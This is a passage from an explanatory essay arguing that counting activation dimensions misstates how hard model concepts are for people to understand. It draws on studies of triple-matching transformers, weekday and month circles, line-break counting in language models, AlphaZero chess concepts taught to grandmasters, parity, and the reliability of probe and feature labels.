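Two layers are also enough when the triple consists of one number and two neighbours elsewhere in the list. The first layer adds each number to the next one, and the second matches these sums with single numbers as if they were ordinary pairs. Both layers need only three coordinates. This resembles chunking, because the network treats the two neighbours as one unit. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models may link a subject, verb and object in a similar way, by joining two of them first and then attaching the third.

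For unrestricted lists, they show that one head with four coordinates is enough to match triples if the network has enough layers. Each layer takes one pair of numbers and checks whether any number in the list completes the triple. A list of 100 numbers has 5,050 pairs, counting each number paired with itself, so the network would need about 5,050 layers, which is too many to be practical.

They conjecture, with an informal argument but no proof, that every standard transformer that computes Match3 needs a width, depth, number of heads or precision that grows as some power of N. According to *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024), proving such limits for transformers with several layers may require a breakthrough in complexity theory, because transformers can simulate a class of circuits whose limits mathematicians don't know how to prove.

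More depth doesn't always make up for handling fewer variables at a time. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) describe networks that keep a vector for every pair, triple or larger group of objects. They call the size of these groups breadth, and treat it as separate from depth and vector length. They cite a theorem that some logical formulas with B variables can't be computed by any network of breadth B − 1, however many layers it has. This is consistent with the result about 5,050 layers, because the theorem is about a single network that has to work for any number of objects, whereas the narrow network for Match3 needs more layers for longer lists.

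Mao and colleagues tested a relation that does split into pairs. Their networks had to select an object of type A, one of type B and one of type C, where A matched B and B matched C. One network had one layer and the other had two, but both had a breadth of 2 and 64 hidden neurons. With 10 objects to choose from, the one-layer network succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the two-layer network every time. With 50 objects, the success rates were 0 and 100 per cent. The second layer let the network combine three variables without extra width.

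### Comparing three tokens at once

Another way to match triples is to change the attention step so that it scores three tokens together. Sanford and colleagues show that one layer of this kind can solve Match3 with five coordinates, compared with three for pairs. It uses two more because the cosine of a sum of three angles expands into four products, while the cosine of a sum of two angles expands into two. The blank token takes up the remaining coordinate in each case.

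With this expansion, the number of products doubles for each further angle, so matching four numbers would take nine coordinates and matching five would take 17. This looks like another case in which width has to grow exponentially with arity, but it only reflects the choice of formula. For three angles, another formula is

cos(a + b + c) = 4/3 × the sum of cos(a − t) × cos(b − t) × cos(c − t) over t = 0°, 120° and 240°

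This formula has three products instead of four. Similar formulas for more angles need only one more product for each added angle, so each added variable would take one more coordinate.

The greater difficulty is the amount of computation required. A text of 2,048 tokens has about 4 million ordered pairs but 8.6 billion ordered triples. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes the computation needed to score every triple as potentially prohibitive.

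To reduce the computation this takes, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, build the score for a triple from the scores of its three pairs. They can then use fast matrix multiplication, so the running time grows more slowly than the cube of the text's length. They prove that one such layer can solve Match3 with two heads and eight coordinates. They also prove that one layer of standard attention of fixed size can't solve it even with infinitely precise numbers, so more precision doesn't get around the original theorem.

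In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested attention over triples in language models. They trained standard models and models of the same size in which every fourth layer scored triples. To limit computation, they let each token combine only 512 tokens in one position of the triple with 32 in the other. The models that scored triples were no better than standard ones when both used 1 billion parameters at a time. When both used 3.5 billion, scoring triples reduced prediction error by 0.45 to 2.27 per cent on four tests of maths, knowledge and coding. A later design, *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026), lets each token use all earlier tokens in both positions.

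The small gains suggest that either ordinary tasks rarely require matching three tokens at once or standard models already do this with several layers. Roy and colleagues also attribute to Sanford's group the claim that standard attention needs exponentially many layers for Match3. That group proved no such result, and its network with one layer per pair shows that the number of layers need not grow faster than the square of the list's length.

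*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) experimentally separates the amount of computation over triples from how a network stores information. Among networks with few layers, those that stored a separate vector for every pair of tokens did better at Match3 than those that used standard attention or attention over triples. All three types did poorly with very little training data. Performance therefore depended partly on whether the network stored vectors for single tokens or for pairs, which can't be determined from a layer's width.

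### Intrinsic dimension and nested sentences

These theorems show what networks could do, but trained language models might use more dimensions when they process relations with more variables. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations*. They gave six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, sets of simple sentences and more complex ones. They then applied the TwoNN estimator of intrinsic dimension to the activations at the last token of each sentence.

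| Simpler sentences | More complex sentences | Which had the higher intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" | "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting" | The complex ones, usually from the middle layers onward |
| "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" | "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" | The complex ones until the middle layers, then neither or the simpler ones |
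| "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" | "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold" | Usually the complex ones, by a small margin |

The sentences in the main version of the first comparison each had four clauses. In the third comparison, the second sentence is ambiguous because either the friend or the mother could have given birth.

The first comparison gives the strongest support for a link with arity. The two versions differ only in using "and" or "that", so neither length nor vocabulary can explain the result. Each verb has one argument, its subject, in the "and" version, while most verbs in the "that" version have a second, such as what the blacksmith is babbling. But the "that" sentences also nest clauses more deeply, one inside another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra arguments or the nesting raises the estimate.

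In the second comparison, both sentences state that the politicians advised the potters and that the potters were waiting. The relations in both have the same arity, so arity can't explain the difference. But the sentence with the clause in the middle puts a higher load on readers, for the same reason as "The boy the girl the man saw met slept".

But after the layers where intrinsic dimension usually peaks, the two estimates converged in some models, and in four of the six models the simpler sentences had the higher estimate. Baroni and colleagues point out that the last word of the simpler sentences is inside the nested clause, which may raise the estimate there. If so, the estimate depends on where in the sentence they took the activation. Each sentence relates the same variables at every layer, so a measure of arity shouldn't reverse the order of the two kinds of sentence from one layer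 to another.

Ambiguity is also a problem for the link between dimensionality and arity. The ambiguous sentence relates the same number of people under either reading, but its estimated dimensionality tended to be higher than that of the unambiguous sentence.

Length had a larger effect across the datasets. Intrinsic dimension was highest for ordinary passages of 100 words, lower for the 18-word sentences with four clauses, and lower again for sentences of 8 and about 13 words. Yet a long passage may contain no relation among many variables. The words in the complex sentences were also less predictable to the models on average, so the estimates might partly reflect this unpredictability. The study shows that the estimate responds to sentence structure but not that it measures the number of related variables, even setting aside the general doubts about comparing intrinsic dimension between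 layers.

### Looking for arity in the arrangement of activations

Kobrosly's artificial prompts vary the arity directly, with relations among three to six tokens. Kobrosly asked whether the activations of tokens in the same relation have a characteristic arrangement.

Three tokens can be pictured as three arrows from the same point. Taken in a fixed order, the arrows are arranged either right-handed or left-handed, and the sign of a determinant, a number calculated from their coordinates, shows which. The same idea extends to larger groups. Kobrosly recorded the signs for groups of tokens that belonged to the same relation and for scrambled groups, which recombined the tokens so that they no longer belonged together. Entropy can measure how consistent the signs are. It is 1 bit if half are positive and half negative, 0.47 bits if 90 per cent agree, and 0 if they all agree.

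The table shows how much lower the entropy was for real relations than for scrambled ones. Higher numbers mean a clearer pattern.

| Llama model | Width | 3 arguments | 4 arguments | 5 arguments | 6 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4,096 | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.826 | 0.953 |
| 70 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.306 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 0.397 |
| 405 billion parameters | 16,384 | 0.114 | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.375 |

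Groups with as many tokens as the relation had arguments, such as groups of five for a five-argument relation, gave clearer patterns than smaller groups from the same relations. This held for all 12 combinations of model and arity, although the margin was only 0.041 for three arguments in the largest model. The table uses the best layer for each combination, which could exaggerate the results, but the patterns remained when Kobrosly used half the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to test it.

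This is evidence that the arrangement of activations reflects which tokens belong together and how many, but not that relations with more arguments take up more dimensions. Before calculating any signs, Kobrosly used a fixed random projection to reduce every activation to the same 64 coordinates, then matched the number of dimensions analysed to the size of the group. The method therefore measures how consistent the signs are, not how many dimensions a relation occupies.

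The differences between models don't suggest that width helps either. The widest model had the weakest pattern at every arity, though its results were the most consistent when the wording of the prompts changed. Six activations can span at most six dimensions, and even the narrowest model has 4,096, so none was close to running out of dimensions.

A second experiment tested whether the arrangement affects the models' answers. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models read 32 prompts containing grids of YES and NO markers, each in two versions with different correct answers. Kobrosly changed the activations at the markers in one version so that their arrangement relative to one another matched the other version's, while keeping their average the same. The models then tended to give the other version's answer. Changing only the average, or adding noise of the same size, had almost no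 effect. The prompts didn't vary the number of arguments, but the result suggests that the models represent at least some relations through the relative arrangement of several activations, which the width of any one activation doesn't measure.

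## How counting dimensions exaggerates the gap

Many people treat high dimensionality as a barrier to human understanding. The sociologist Jenna Burrell made the best case for this in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), arguing that machine learning would be opaque even to a programmer with full access to the code. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities at once to get the best results, and nothing in that process makes the outcome resemble human reasoning.

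Burrell's example is a spam filter. The filter learns from emails that people have sorted, and gives each word in its vocabulary a weight. To judge a new email, it adds up the weights of its words and compares the total with a threshold. A person recognises a typical scam by its story, in which a stranger with a fortune needs help moving it abroad. The filter has only a list of weights, and an ordinary word like "our" can count heavily towards spam.

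Suppose the vocabulary has 2,000 words. Each email is then a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and the score relates 2,001 variables, which no split-and-rejoin test can reduce. But it is a sum, like the exam total, so its interaction order is 1 and anyone can work it out by adding one weight at a time. (The verdict is different, since one extra word changes it only if the total was already near the threshold.)

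Burrell is still right that the filter is hard to understand. Someone who wants to know what sort of honest email it would block has to survey 2,000 weights, and no one can keep that many in mind. The difficulty comes from the number of parts, meaning the separate pieces a person must know to reproduce the whole. This differs from the number of dimensions, because if 1,900 of the weights were zero, the filter would still have 2,000 axes but only 100 parts. It also differs from the number of variables someone has to relate in one step.

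The distinction matters because people can cope with many parts when they can consider each one separately. They can sort the weights by size, ignore the small ones, group related words, or divide the list among colleagues and add up the results. These methods don't help much with eight interacting variables that can't be split, because no colleague's share would make sense without the others.

Burrell's point about meaning also remains valid. A person may understand exactly how the weight for "our" affects the score and still not see why the word has that weight. Neither the number of dimensions nor the number of variables measures this problem.

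### Adding days and months

The spam filter has many dimensions and many parts, but language models can also use a very wide activation for a concept with few parts and few variables. The days of the week are the best-known example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by training sparse autoencoders and grouping dictionary directions that point in similar ways. The strongest direction in the weekday group mostly affected a point's distance from the centre, so the full shape is closer to a cone, but the circle's two directions are enough to tell the days apart.

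A model might have such a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day and every number of days from one to seven. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8, about what guessing would produce, even though it has the circle too.

To find out whether the two better models used their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activations directly:

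1. They recorded the activation at the starting day's token for all 49 prompts and kept the five directions along which it varied most.
2. They fitted a map from those five numbers to a circle, with the days spaced a seventh of a turn apart.
3. In a prompt about Monday, say, they moved the point on the circle to Thursday's place and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.
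4. They measured how far the model's preference shifted from the answer that is right for Monday to the one that is right for Thursday.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. The rest of the activation held only an average, so it carried no information about which day the prompt was about. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the model used the angle to determine the day.

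The starting day therefore takes up two of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, and the split-and-rejoin test confirms that the rule relates three variables. Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 true triples. Any starting day can occur with any result, given the right duration, and the same goes for the other two pairs of columns, so each two-column table contains all 49 possible pairs. Rejoining two of these tables gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 rows, of which 294 are false. Adding the third table removes none of the false rows, so the rule can't be reduced to relations between pairs of variables.

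Engels and colleagues built on a smaller case from 2023, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues decoded a network trained only to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network placed each number at an angle on several circles and combined the angles, much as someone can add hours by turning the hand of a clock. The table of true sums has 12,769 rows, about 260 times as many as the table for weekdays, but both relations have three variables.

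Later research changed the account of how a language model does this. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. August is month 8, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. The model does arrange the months in a circle, but it doesn't add by moving around that circle. The addition relies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a place. Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the feedforward block of one layer.

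A follow-up paper, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), described the starting month with four of these periods, which take seven directions, and the number of months to add with another seven. If dimensions measured difficulty, the starting month would have become more than three times as complicated since 2024. But the model still has to work out the same two relations, a ternary one followed by a binary one that maps 14 to February.

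These 14 directions don't account for everything the model does. Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent of questions in the full set, which had sums up to 96. Todd and colleagues trained it to bring the 14 directions closer to ideal circles, without training it on the answers, and its accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. Ordinary training on the answers gave 71.9 per cent. But when they copied only the improved values along those directions back into the original model, it reached 37.3 per cent. Copying the values along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain.

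The model's reliability therefore depends partly on directions outside the circles, and a full account of its mistakes would have to include them. These directions make the mechanism harder to describe, but they don't add a variable to the arithmetic.

### Where to break a line

Much of the text language models learn from has lines of limited length, and the models learn to predict where each line will end. This is harder for a model than for a person, who can see the edge of the page, because a model receives tokens that don't come labelled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts these line endings.

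One of their examples has lines of at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. To get this right, it has to keep track of the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early-layer activations separately for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, a little like a spring. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, although it spans six dimensions.

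The model uses six dimensions to represent one number, which makes the count more precise and easier to use. If the 150 counts lay along a single direction, either the activations for high counts would have to be very large or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the counts apart without needing such large activations. It also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one curve against another, which is impossible on a line. The extra dimensions don't represent anything else that a person would have to keep in mind.

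The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the token for the previous line break. Certain attention heads compare the two curves by rotating one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which gives a strong match when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Together they estimate the number of characters remaining, mostly in two dimensions.

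Late in the network, this estimate and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. In 91 per cent of comparisons, a position where the line should break got a higher reading than one where it shouldn't. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

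The decision relates four variables: characters so far, line width, length of the next word, and whether to break. Splitting a table of these variables loses information, because whether to break depends on the other three together. But if we add a column for characters remaining, we can split the table into two ternary relations that rejoin without false rows.

| Step | Variables | Example |
|---|---|---|
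| Find the room left | Characters so far, line width, characters remaining | 42, 50, 8 |
| Decide whether the word fits | Characters remaining, length of next word, break or not | 8, 10, break |

There is evidence that the model itself has this extra column, whereas the running total for exam marks could be an analyst's invention. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the estimate of characters remaining with the average for another value, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Changing the character count within its six dimensions had a similar effect, and deleting those dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

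So a model with thousands of coordinates breaks lines by a rule familiar to anyone who has used a typewriter. How the model carries out the rule is more complicated. Many attention heads each contribute a rough estimate of the character count, based on the number of tokens and their average length, then correct it for unusually long or short tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this the most complicated mechanism they studied. They also leave some parts unexplained, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

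This is Burrell's difficulty with the number of parts, but that number depends on how someone describes the model. A dictionary of 10 million features represents the character count with ten separate features, each active over its own range of counts, and the curve replaces all ten. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the needless complication in researchers' understanding of the model if they stop at the ten features. A large number of parts may therefore reflect a poor description rather than a difficult concept.

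Someone who knows only the two-step rule also can't predict everything the model will do. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. In records of changes to computer code, @@ can mark a point from which to start counting, and some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the @@. Most of the 180 character pairs that the researchers tried disrupted the prediction less.

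### Line breaking in open models

Only Anthropic can examine the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. Researchers at the technology company T-Tech studied five families of these models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and checked how often each model's most likely next token contained a line break where one belonged.

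| Model | Width | Correct line breaks | Variation among average activations in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 768 | 12–20% across all sizes | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.1% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 63.8% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 77.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 62.5% | 95.3% |

A model's width predicts these results poorly. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates and placed 19.7 per cent of the line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410M has 1,024 and placed 63.8 per cent correctly. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to the training data, since some models were trained on much more text with wrapped lines.

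The last column is less impressive than it looks because averaging removes everything that varies between tokens with the same count, and a smooth curve through the averages will often fit into a few directions anyway. Pythia-160M has a compact curve but still misses most line breaks. T-Tech's evidence is also correlational, because its researchers didn't test the effect of changing the activations.

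Todd and colleagues did so in Llama-3.1-8B, where three directions captured 96.8 per cent of the variation among the averages, close to T-Tech's 97.1 per cent for the same model. Removing those three directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random ones had little or no effect. As with the months, copying in a cleaner version of the curve barely helped, reducing the average error from 13.5 characters to 12.9. Training the model to produce the cleaner curve reduced it to 7.3.

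In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small network as it learned the task from scratch. The curve appeared at about the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the curve's directions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed. This supports the view that networks use the curve, although a network trained on a single artificial task may be tidier than a language model.

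These studies agree that a count of characters takes up a few dimensions, but they differ on how many. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation took six dimensions in Claude 3.5 Haiku and only three in Llama-3.1-8B, although the rule for breaking a line is the same in both.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People understood weekdays and line breaks before anyone looked inside a model. It would be more convincing to find in a large network a concept that people didn't have, and teach it to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

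*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already reported that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts it had learned that people didn't know.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible continuations, so for each position they had the line of play it preferred and several it rejected. They searched for a direction that gave higher readings along the preferred line than along the rejected ones and used as few coordinates as possible. They then used other positions where the same direction separated good lines from bad ones as examples of the concept.

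Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in the example positions, could learn it from some of the examples and apply it to others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because the main directions in AlphaZero's own games didn't describe those concepts consistently better than the main directions in human games did. This left fewer than 2 in 100 of the candidates.

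In the experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
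|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, that mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

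The design also leaves other explanations open. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with four per concept, the later ones could well have been slightly easier by chance. No comparison group attempted both sets without studying AlphaZero's lines in between. The grandmasters may also have learned a more general habit, such as looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves.

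In a position illustrating one of the concepts the grandmasters were learning, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

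The value of the sacrifice therefore depends on the pawn, much as the influence of an important occasion depends on how much money a diner has. A club player can follow this part of the idea, which is an interaction, once somebody points it out. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not capture a whole concept, and they can't say exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this one solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

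The AlphaZero layers they searched have 16,384 coordinates, four times the width of Mistral 7B. A few dozen examples still helped some people, which shouldn't have happened if width were the obstacle. In an earlier preprint on the same research, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. This is reasonable for the concepts they tested, but they had kept only concepts that another network could learn. The discarded candidates aren't evidence that some of the knowledge is beyond human grasp either, because many may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position.

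The grandmasters' success is evidence against width as a barrier, but it doesn't show how many variables the concepts relate. The grandmasters learned from examples, so they could have come to recognise the right kind of move by feel, and the limit of four doesn't apply to that kind of recognition.

Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games into the network, and the same number from games between grandmasters, and counted the independent directions that the activations spanned. In one layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They informally describe this count as a proxy for the number of concepts, and take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack.

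Counting dimensions is a sensible way to decide which layers to search, but a difference of 412 dimensions does not show that AlphaZero has 412 concepts that people lack. One concept can take up several directions, and with superposition, many concepts can share a few. The difference also does not show that any of the missing concepts would be hard to learn.

### How to recognise the error

When evaluating a published claim that something in a model is too high-dimensional for people to understand, it helps to check whether the number of dimensions would change if engineers made the model wider. If it would, the number isn't a fact about the concept.

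A model that represents concepts in 4,096 dimensions also represents the days of the week that way, and people understand those easily, so the number of dimensions doesn't show that a concept is beyond human grasp. Counting only the directions used for the one concept is an improvement, but a person doesn't need to keep six things in mind to understand a character count that the model represents with six directions.

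Some researchers make a similar leap without giving a number of dimensions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien" representations.

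The fall in accuracy shows that these concepts become harder to read from the deeper layers, but not that whatever replaces them is harder for a person to understand. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of characters in a line is easiest to read at layer 5 and becomes harder to read in later layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku turns its own character count into an estimate of the characters remaining, which is a familiar idea. Something similar might happen in the chess network, where a deeper layer could hold a judgement about which move to play instead of the features that led to it. Or the deeper layers might contain something people can't understand. To tell which is true, we would need to find out what the deeper layers represent, and then how many variables it relates.

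A better claim would state which variables interact and why nobody has managed to split them. If the difficulty is instead the number of parts, as with the spam filter, the claim should include that number and the description it depends on, because someone may later find a shorter description.

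## How counting dimensions hides the gap

Counting dimensions can also make a concept look simpler than it is. A concept can still be hard for people to grasp even if a model represents it along one direction and researchers can describe it in two or three words. The single direction shows only that the outcome of some relation is one number, not how many variables determine that number or how they interact.

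The dial that Halford and colleagues use to illustrate chunking has the same problem, because it shows a speed without the distance and time behind it. Suppose an engineer who had never heard of speed studied a car's electronics and found a signal that read 60. The engineer could watch it rise on motorways and fall in towns, label it "open road", and predict it fairly well, but couldn't work out that it would read 60 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 80 for a trip that covered twice the distance in 1.5 times the time.

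Speed relates only three variables, so anyone who discovers the relation can understand it. Other concepts that fit on a dial relate many more.

### Parity and a table with no pattern

The string 10110010 has four ones, so its parity is even. Suppose a network computes the parity of eight-bit strings and stores the answer along one direction, as +1 for odd and −1 for even. The concept takes up one dimension, and "odd number of ones" is a complete and accurate label.

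The relation links nine variables: the eight bits and the answer. Its table has 256 rows, one for each string. If we remove any one column, the other eight contain every possible combination exactly once. Rejoining these smaller tables therefore gives all 512 combinations of nine values, half of which are not in the original table. No set of smaller tables recovers the relation, so its effective complexity is nine, more than twice the human limit.

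Parity is also hard to recognise from examples. Exactly half of the strings that start with 1 are odd, and so are half of those that start with 0, so the first bit alone doesn't help predict the answer. Even seven bits don't help without the eighth. An analyst who measured the average effect of each bit would conclude that none mattered.

Yet a child can work out the parity of eight bits by keeping a running answer. For 10110010, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the steps are:

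| Step | Running answer | Next bit | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the first bit) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the seven steps relates three variables. This is segmentation, as with the running total of exam marks.

Any step can go wrong. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that the final answer is wrong exactly when an odd number of steps are wrong, because mistakes cancel in pairs. If each of s steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − (1 − 2ε)ˢ)/2. With a 1 per cent failure rate, that is 6.6 per cent for eight bits and 43 per cent for a hundred bits, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

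Now suppose someone does toss a coin once for each of the 256 strings and records the results in a table. A network could keep the answer along one direction here too, and the table would almost certainly link all nine variables. But probably no short chain of steps would compute it. There are 2²⁵⁶ such tables. Chains of 20 steps, where each step combines two bits or earlier results by one of the 16 possible rules for two bits, can compute fewer than 2²²⁰ of them, or less than one in 60 billion.

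A person could still look up a string in the printed table. The first bit selects half of the table, the second selects half of what remains, and so on for eight steps. Each step relates three variables: the current part of the table, the next bit and the smaller part. But the person would have to keep 256 unrelated answers at hand, whereas the running answer for parity has only two possible values. So low arity at every step isn't enough to make a breakdown usable.

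| Rule for eight bits | Directions that hold the answer | Variables linked | Steps that combine two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| The number of ones is odd | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Coin-toss table | 1 | 9, almost always | More than 20, almost always |

Parity and the coin-toss table have the same arity, but only parity is easy to grasp. High arity prevents us from grasping a concept only when the concept can't be broken down in a usable way, and the number of directions is the same whether or not it can.

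### What a probe leaves out

Researchers often look for concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept's value from an activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the value, but not how the network computed it, because the rule for computing it is in the weights of the earlier layers.

Research on logical validity shows how much a one-word label can omit. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting one direction reversed nearly all of the model's judgements about validity, so validity looks like a one-dimensional concept with an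 obvious name.

The model's accuracy gives a different impression. These are its scores when it answered without writing out any reasoning:

| | Conclusion is true | Conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Argument is valid | 100% | 61% |
| Argument is invalid | 68% | 98% |

The model tended to accept arguments with true conclusions and reject those with false ones. But a valid argument can have a false conclusion, as in "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats." Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the direction for validity was similar to the direction for truth. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For two unrelated concepts, it was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the direction for truth also changed the model's judgements about validity.

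The verdict therefore depends on a variable that the label "valid" leaves out. A researcher who tested the probe only on valid arguments with true conclusions and invalid arguments with false ones would not notice this dependence. The bias shrank a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning, so what a reading depends on can also change with how people use the model.

### How well labels predict a feature

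Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read passages where a feature is active and write a short description. To test the description, a second model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The OpenAI researchers who introduced this test in 2023 warned that a description can pass by naming something that only tends to accompany the true cause, and that it may then fail on different data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats this warning.

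Some labels do predict activations fairly well. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 used one feature's description to predict its activation in 24 new cases. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67. That is useful accuracy, but it accounts for less than half of the variation (0.67² is 0.45), and the result is for one feature.

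*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two feature labels that were true of the passages that prompted them but far too broad. The public library Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as web development instructions, but new passages written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. The feature responded to a narrower topic, the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

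The opposite problem occurs when a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it for ten more like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with excellent scores on the usual test, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new passages resembled the originals, Tian and colleagues mixed some that had not activated the feature with genuine examples. Human judges found 79 per cent of these non-activating passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine examples.

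About 94 per cent of these well-labelled features therefore responded to more than half of the new passages, which is a good result for the labels. But Tian and colleagues had excluded most of their initial sample because the features were rare or depended on more distant context. The excluded features are the most likely to depend on several conditions at once. Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew, so dividing a model into more features doesn't necessarily make the labels more reliable.

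A label's reported score also depends on the test. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different tests can give conflicting results for the same label, and that there is no correct answer to check them against.

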